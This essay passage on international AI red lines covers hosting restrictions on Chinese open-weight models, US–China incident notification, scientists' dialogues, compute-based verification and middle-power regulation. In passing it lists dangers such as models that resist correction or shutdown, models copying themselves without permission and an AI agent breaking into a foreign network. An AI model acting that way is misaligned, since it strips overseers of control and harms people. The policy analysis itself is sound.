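After a model is published, a government can still put pressure on the companies that host it. An article in Lawfare describes American proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Hosting rules could inconvenience a criminal who relies on a commercial service, since running a model as large as GLM-5.2 requires expensive hardware. They would not stop anyone who can rent servers in another country, and they would take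 the model away from many law-abiding users. Tech Policy Press reports that the campaign against such restrictions also helped win open-weight models their exemption from the US review framework, and considers that exemption excessive.

A government could instead restrict its own developers before they publish. An earlier article in Just Security objects that identity checks on users would destroy what makes open models useful without doing much about foreign risks. This objection is fair for a rule covering all open models, but weaker for a capability red line that applies only to the few models more capable than any already available to download, because only their release gives attackers something new.

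### Agreements between governments and scientists

Most developers of frontier models are in the United States or China, so a red line that both countries enforced would leave few other sources of models that cross it. In the autumn of 2026 the two governments made progress in talks on AI safety and on a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to the American news site KSL. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, a prompt notice could keep China from mistaking the accident for an attack. Chinese officials could check the notice against their own records of the break-in, but they could not detect an incident that left no trace in China. A notice sent after an incident would also come too late to warn of what the model could do. The mechanism would come closer to supporting a red line if it also required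 notice of dangerous test results.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, is much broader. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them enforceable. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December. Some of the call's examples would be much easier to check than others. Testers could examine a model for the ability to copy itself without permission, but checking whether a country had let AI make decisions about launching nuclear weapons would require access to some of its best-kept secrets.

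The Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law, has proposed seven domains for red lines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the Roundtable's 2025 report, among other sources, on help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and models that resist correction or shutdown. Negotiators can use a list of domains as an agenda, but they would still need a test for whether a model has crossed a line. Hacking is the easiest of the three dangers to verify at present because evaluators in several countries already have practice networks for it.

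Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines in March 2024. In Venice that September they asked governments to support research on verification, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that are specific and verifiable. Scientists at such meetings can help in a way diplomats cannot, by running the same test in two countries and comparing the results, but they have no authority to enter a data centre or demand a model's weights.

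### What inspectors could check

An agreement to limit training is easier to verify than an agreement to limit ability, because large training runs need a lot of equipment. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A 90-day training run of 10^26 operations then needs:

> 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000 chips

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these chips would use about 45 megawatts, enough for inspectors to notice the building and its power lines. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could have matched the first model of that size in December 2026 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. That would take about 1,300 chips and less than two megawatts, which a country could hide in an ordinary commercial building. Inspectors could therefore use limits on computing power to verify who is building the most advanced models, but the limits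 would become less and less useful for detecting who has caught up with the previous year's.

Inspectors need access to a model to verify its abilities directly. Neither the United States nor China is likely to hand over the weights of its best models, and each would suspect the other of hiding a stronger one. Published weights avoid this problem because either government can download a model such as GLM-5.3 and test it without permission. The two could therefore begin by agreeing that their developers will not publish any model that passes a hacking test both governments accept. Each could check the other's compliance on the day of any release. The agreement would not restrict what either country's intelligence services do in private, which makes it less ambitious but more plausible. It would still stop developers from giving the ability to every criminal at once by publishing the weights.

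### Countries that build no frontier models

Most countries are subject to red lines that another country sets. At the G7 summit in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron complained that the United States could cut off access "from one day to the next", according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Switching to Chinese models makes a country dependent on China instead. Beijing cannot take back open models that foreign users have already downloaded, but Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads China's draft controls as a signal that it can stop the supply of new ones, on which many foreign start-ups and research institutions rely.

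*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of the four areas it covered: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

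Anton Leicht, a critic cited in the same study, thinks these countries should focus on how people use AI, because they have little hope of constraining American developers. Another objection is that a company can satisfy European rules by writing extra documents for European customers while selling the same model everywhere. But many of the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and a company that has to make a model safer for Europe may find it cheaper to sell that version to everyone.

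The argument for European influence is stronger for models sold through an API than for open weights. A Chinese company that publishes a model online may have no European office to fine, and a European criminal can download the model whatever the law says. But smaller countries can test published weights as easily as the great powers can, whereas they can test Mythos only if Anthropic and the US government allow it. Chile or Kenya could join a shared testing centre, receive its findings within days of a release and tell hospitals and power companies which flaws to fix first. To verify claims about closed models, these countries would have to make access for testers a condition of selling to their governments, and they would have more bargaining power if they bought together.
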